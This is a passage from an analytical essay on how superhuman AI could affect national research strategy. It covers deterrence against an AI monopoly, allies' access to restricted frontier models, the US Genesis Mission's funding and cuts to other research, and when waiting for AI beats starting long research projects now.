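Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader would keep its monopoly, because rivals would act to stop it. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the leader's training runs, launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, use missiles. They call the resulting stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke China instead of securing a monopoly.

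Sabotage would work best against a large project that satellites can see. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. They also point out that a rival has much less reason to attack if the leader's advantage grows gradually, because no single small step is worth a war. Sabotage might therefore prevent a sudden monopoly but not a slow one. A stand-off between two great powers would also do little for research in a third country, except by postponing superintelligence for everyone.

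In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack its rivals' programmes, seek approval for air strikes on them, share its AI or simply enjoy rapid growth until they caught up. A one-year lead with 10% growth would leave the winner 10% richer. Sandberg's nuclear precedent from the 1998 discussion is discouraging, since the American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only four years.

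Gwern's challenge is strong if the lead is temporary. If the lead grows by itself, the leading country does not need a plan, but it would need time. Even in RAND's runs with self-reinforcing AI, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Gwern is probably right that a government with a one-year lead would struggle to make it permanent without doing something it would find unacceptable.

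### Countries without a frontier AI company

Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced models, so their position depends on what others are willing to sell them, which changed quickly in 2026.

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute already had. According to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, Anthropic denied EU regulators access, while OpenAI said it would give the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got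 Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

In June, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) describes European frustration before the July meeting that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models.

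The ban lasted only a few weeks. A ministry could manage without a model for that long, but a laboratory that had dismissed its data analysts would be in serious trouble. The case also shows that a buyer has to trust both the supplier and its government.

A country in this position could buy several things, each with its own risks:

| What the country buys | What others could withhold | What it would need at home |
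|---|---|---|
| Online access to a leading model | The newest version, particular abilities, or all access at short notice | People who can test the model, and a substitute |
| Chips to run an open model | Further chips, and future open models | Engineers, data centres and electricity |
| Finished results, such as a drug or a design | The method, the underlying data and failed experiments | Laboratories that can reproduce and adapt the result |

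An open model is the obvious substitute if a supplier cuts off access. At the present pace of progress, a country that switched to one would lose about half the capability it had been using. If capability doubled every month and open models stayed four months behind, it would lose fifteen-sixteenths. Open models are therefore a good fallback now, but they would protect a country much less if progress sped up, which is when losing access would matter most. A domestic or regional supplier would help if it could keep up. Semafor reports that the French company Mistral was in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos.

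The country would also need its own research to judge what it bought. Britain could assess Mythos in April because it already had an institute with the staff to do so, although its close relations with the United States may also have helped. An agency without such staff would have to rely on the seller's description of a model's abilities and faults. Testing a model takes specialists and some computing power, but it costs far less than training one.

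Other needs depend on the country. A foreign AI might design an excellent wheat variety, but someone would still have to grow it in local soil to see whether it survived local diseases. Doctors would need trials that included their own patients. A government would want its own experts to check an AI-designed water system or cipher, particularly if the supplier's country might become an adversary.

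For a country behind in AI, absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere, would matter more than making discoveries itself. The country would have less reason to pay for research whose main purpose is to be first, such as a race to find a new material that machines abroad are likely to discover within months. The laboratory doing that research might still be worth keeping to test whether the material works.

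## How governments have planned research with superhuman AI in view

In October 2016 a White House committee on technology published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee described the argument for an intelligence explosion and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It agreed with private-sector experts that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It also argued that the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not the concerns were justified.

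That was a sensible way to plan research at the time, because AI researchers surveyed that year thought machines able to do every task were about a scientist's whole career away. By 2024, they thought such machines were only 18 years away. Most people who start a doctorate in 2026 will still be working then, so research ministries now have more reason to ask whether their longest commitments will still be needed by the time they end.

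### The Genesis Mission

The largest government programme to apply AI to science is the American Genesis Mission. President Trump signed the order creating it on 24 November 2025, the science journalist Adrian Cho reported. The Department of Energy runs it under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science and a former director of research at IBM. In November 2026 Gil told a conference audience that the ultimate goal was to double, within a decade, "the productivity and impact" of the trillion dollars a year that the United States spends on research, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

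If research output doubled over ten years, growing steadily by about 7.2% a year, the decade would produce as much research as about 14 years at the starting pace. That would be a great success for a science ministry, but far less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

Gil has also spoken of a future in which research goes a hundred times as fast, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The two numbers are compatible if only about half of the work speeds up a hundredfold.

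It is unclear how anyone would know whether productivity and impact had doubled. Without an agreed measure and a starting value, the government could report almost any result as progress. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that Congress demand clarity about the mission's concrete goals and then support it.

The Department of Energy now uses "Super Intelligence" in announcements where it would once have written "AI", as in the fellowship programme described in The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). The term covers software for finding better ways to extract rare-earth elements, so its use is not evidence that the department expects machines to surpass the best humans.

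### How the platform works

The mission's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, which gives researchers shared access to data, computers and AI tools. It draws on the department's 17 national laboratories and their roughly 40,000 staff. In December 2025, Gil told a House committee how parts of the platform worked, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. A scientist asks a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer and analyses the results. It then starts an experiment, whose results feed into the next round.

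Much of the expected speed comes from *surrogate models*. Researchers run an accurate but slow simulation many times, then train a neural network on the results to predict what the simulation would produce. In fusion research, such networks can be thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulation, according to POWER's *The Genesis Mission*. At 10,000 times the speed, a month-long simulation takes about four minutes. However, a network is usually reliable only for cases similar to its training data. Engineers who want to try a very different reactor would still have to run the slow simulation and eventually build a physical device.

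Preparing the data may be harder than building the models. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department's first $320 million went mainly to national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne. The money paid for a shared "science cloud" and for new models trained on decades of laboratory data. A year later, teams had prepared hundreds of datasets, but Gil said that a huge amount of work remained and that many instruments still needed upgrading. He also pointed out that an AI system cannot necessarily use data that people can download. For example, a file of measurements may be of little use to a program if nobody recorded the instrument's settings.

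In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 research projects, about 5% of the more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, so existing research institutions lead more than 90% of the projects. This fits the view Gil gave in Nuwer's (2026) interview, *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum computers are "the new scientific instruments of our time", comparable to telescopes and microscopes. On this view, AI multiplies what scientists can do and does not replace them.

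### Public money and company contributions

The headline figures for Genesis combine very different things:

| Announced | Amount | Source | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Grants, funding calls, data and facilities |
| July 2026 | More than $1.5 billion over two fiscal years | Department of Defense | Planned funding |
| October 2026 | $434 million | Department of Energy | 297 grants in the first year |
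| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies | Computing credits and AI tools |

The first row comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the second from the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and the third from UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. The $5 billion probably includes the other two federal amounts, so adding them would count the same money twice. Even if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be less than 3% of what the federal government committed to research in fiscal 2024.

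Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the company contributions, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. None of the contributions are in cash. The White House did not say what period the credits cover or how it valued them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. A credit with a list price of $1 may cost the company much less than $1 to provide, especially if its computers would otherwise be idle. However, demand for computing is already high, and it is unclear how the companies will set capacity aside for science, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

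The credits are valuable to a university group that cannot afford them, but they cannot pay a technician or repair a microscope. Their supply also depends on relations between the companies and the government. Anthropic was one of the mission's first partners. By March 2026 it was no longer listed on the mission's website, and the department was reviewing all its uses of the company's technology because of a dispute with the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. In October Anthropic was back among the donors. A laboratory that had built its methods around Claude might have had to switch models in between.

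By the first anniversary, company contributions had reached $2.5 billion and about 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium. But Gil said "we are limited by funding", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 budget by late November, so the department was operating at the previous year's funding level.

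### Cuts to other research

The main criticism of Genesis is that the government is promoting AI for science while trying to cut research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the central federal funder of basic research, received about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026. The president requested $4.0 billion for 2027, a cut of 55%. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis grants but warned that they could not substitute for the NSF. He pointed out that the NSF had funded decades of the research that led to today's AI.

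The proposed cut would take $4.8 billion a year from the NSF, nearly as much as the whole federal commitment to Genesis. If output depended only on money and productivity, the agency's remaining researchers would have to be 2.2 times as productive to make up for the cut. That is more than the doubling Genesis is meant to achieve in a decade.

The administration also asked for large cuts for fiscal 2026, including a cut from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion for the Energy Department's own basic research, as DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* shows. But a law that the Senate passed in January 2026 largely reversed the planned science cuts, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026).

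The administration has already ended or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not match its priorities. One belonged to Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist, who learned in January that the programme behind his grant was ending and later won money from Genesis. He told Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that he was fortunate his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes. A biologist doing equally good work without AI could not easily have switched to Genesis funding.

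Some critics also say Genesis takes money directly from other fields. Granted AI, a company blog and so a weak source, reported that the mission was expected to take 10% of each programme's budget in the Energy Department's Office of Science, which would leave no money to renew expiring grants in nuclear physics. Ten per cent of the office's budget would be about $820 million. The department's $434 million in first-year grants and the earlier $320 million total about $750 million, so the claimed size is plausible. But ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that other offices, including the department's nuclear energy office, paid for some projects.

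In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, he had also denied that the department's new offices for AI and fusion were in tension with basic science. He called them complementary and said that earlier success in basic research had created the opportunity to build an industry.

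Both sides could be partly right. Genesis supports particle physics, for example, through grants for AI that helps to run accelerators or calculate how quarks behave. A physicist could therefore lose an ordinary grant while the field as a whole got some of the money back through Genesis. But unless Congress adds money for Genesis, its grants use money that the department could have spent on something else, however it describes the transfer.

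The administration's stated reasons for the cuts concern which people should do research, and do not include a claim that AI will soon do it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants to move money from established institutions to individual scientists, start-ups and independent laboratories, according to AIP. In its plans for Genesis, the United States treats AI as a way to multiply the output of research, but its budget requests would greatly reduce the amount of research being done.

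### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have written similar plans with smaller budgets. Britain's *AI for Science Strategy* of November 2025 provides up to £137 million for data, computing and training, and its first mission is to speed up drug discovery. Five months earlier, the government had promised £86 billion for research over four years, which suggests that it expects to need the rest of its research system until at least 2030.

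In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Yet the Commission's strategy for AI in science, published that October, still plans for a research system with many human scientists. It includes €600 million for access to computing and €58 million for research networks and doctoral training.

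In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council put science first among the areas to transform with AI. This policy too treats AI as a way to get more from laboratories, and it calls for AI-driven research methods, smarter large research facilities and better scientific datasets.

The United States has also started a $1 billion research partnership with Japan, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The partnership's first project is to develop laboratories that AI and robots can run. These would replace some of technicians' work, but the partners plan to build them with joint teams from existing institutions.

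None of these plans treats AI as a substitute for a national research system. This is only weak evidence against the irrelevance claim, because research ministries write most such plans and are unlikely to predict that their work will become pointless. The plans show that governments have not yet acted on the claim, even where a leader expects human-level reasoning within a year.

### The argument for waiting

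If AI will soon do ten years of research in one, it might seem wasteful to start a ten-year project now. A version of this argument works well for computing. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Chris Gottbrath and colleagues considered a calculation that would take *L* months on today's computer. If the speed of new computers doubles every 18 months, someone who waits *s* months before buying one will finish after

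*s* + *L* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

Waiting helps if *L* is more than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. For a ten-year calculation, the best plan is to wait 40 months and then compute for 26, which finishes the job in five and a half years.

People have also applied the argument to research and public problems in general. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophers and mathematicians could leave some timeless questions to more capable successors and meanwhile work on making sure those successors turn out well. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI to solve the climate problem than hold AI back to save energy.

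In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, former White House science official Cole Donovan (2025) argues against cutting research while waiting for superintelligence. He summarizes the case for such cuts as "Why use resources today if the rest of our problems are solved tomorrow?" A superintelligence would still need observations of the world, he writes, and the cuts could destroy the instruments and drive away the people who provide them.

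Suppose a project takes people ten years, and AI able to do it in one year arrives in year *T*. A government that waits for the AI will finish in year *T* + 1, which is sooner than year 10 only if *T* is less than 9.

But a government that starts now can also hand the project over when the AI arrives. By then people have done *T*/10 of the work, so the AI needs only 1 − *T*/10 of a year to finish. Here is when each plan would finish if the AI arrived early or late:

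| Plan | AI arrives in year 4 | AI arrives in year 20 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AI | Year 5 | Year 21 | 13 years |
| Wait, but start in year 5 if there is no AI | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 years |
| Start now and never use AI | Year 10 | Year 10 | 10 years |
| Start now and hand over to AI | Year 4.6 | Year 10 | 7.3 years |

Starting now and handing the project over to the AI when it arrives is never slower than waiting, so the case for waiting is mainly about money. If the project costs $10 million a year and the AI arrives in year 4, the government will have spent $40 million to finish about five months sooner. If the AI arrives in year 20, starting now brings the result 11 years sooner than waiting. Whether protection against a late arrival is worth $40 million depends on how likely a late arrival is and what else the government could spend the money on.

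The table also gives a project no value until it ends. But a ten-year programme to breed better wheat might release a new variety every two years, so farmers would already be growing two of them by year 4. Nor does the table include the time needed to train new researchers. Suppose a government closes its research groups and stops training students while it waits for superhuman AI, then gives up waiting in year 5. An American doctorate takes six or seven years, so the new scientists would be ready around year 11 or 12, and the project would end in year 21 or 22 instead of year 15.

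Superhuman AI could not speed up some projects, such as a study that follows patients for ten years, so a government that waited for it would get its data late.

The argument for waiting is stronger for work that consists almost entirely of thinking. In October 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a five-year British grant to lead the conversion of the proof of Fermat's last theorem into code that a computer can check. Claude finished such a conversion less than two years later. Anyone who wanted only the finished code would have done better to wait. But Buzzard's project was also meant to produce reusable mathematics and train people to write it. Claude also probably benefited from years of similar work by volunteers.

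### What to fund when the date is uncertain

The committee of 2016 asked which policies would be right whether or not superintelligence was coming. The same test is useful for research budgets, although it now separates some kinds of spending from others:

| Spending | If AI progress is fast | If it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing old research data | Machines can learn from it | Scientists can reuse it |
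| Training people to test and check results | They can judge the machines' work | They can do research themselves |
| Instruments that run without an operator | They can keep up with more ideas | Each one gets more use |
| Long records of patients, soil or climate | Machines cannot go back and collect them | Scientists need them too |
| A very large purchase of AI chips now | The country has them when they matter most | Cheaper chips soon overtake them |
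| A ten-year project of pure analysis | AI may redo it in months | The country gets the result |
| Closing fields that AI might take over | The government saves money | The country loses people and results |

The first four make sense whether progress is fast or slow. Buying chips and closing research fields are bets on fast progress, and the long analysis project is a bet on slow progress. If AI computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, a country that buys all its chips today but doesn't need them for five years will have paid about six times what it would have paid by waiting. It could instead buy some now and more each year, as long as suppliers will still sell to it.

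Much of the Genesis Mission falls on the safer side of the table. Cleaning up data is worthwhile, as is better equipment. In October 2026 the department and the NSF announced more than $100 million for scientific instruments and automated laboratories, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*. The department also plans to spend up to $100 million on doctoral fellowships that combine AI with another science, though most of that depends on future budgets. The fellows are supposed to finish in four years, a shorter commitment that would help if AI changes what scientists need to know. If AI progress is slow, they may miss the extra years of laboratory experience. The proposed cut to the NSF is on the riskier side because, whatever its motive, it would benefit science only if AI made the remaining researchers much more productive very soon.

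Governments can also make long projects less risky by funding them in stages. Most of the first Genesis grants last nine months, which makes it easy to change course but is too short for a clinical study or a new instrument. Outside experts could instead review a ten-year project every two or three years and test whether AI can do the remaining work. If it can, the government would save most of the remaining cost, and the team would have the data and experience to check the AI's results.
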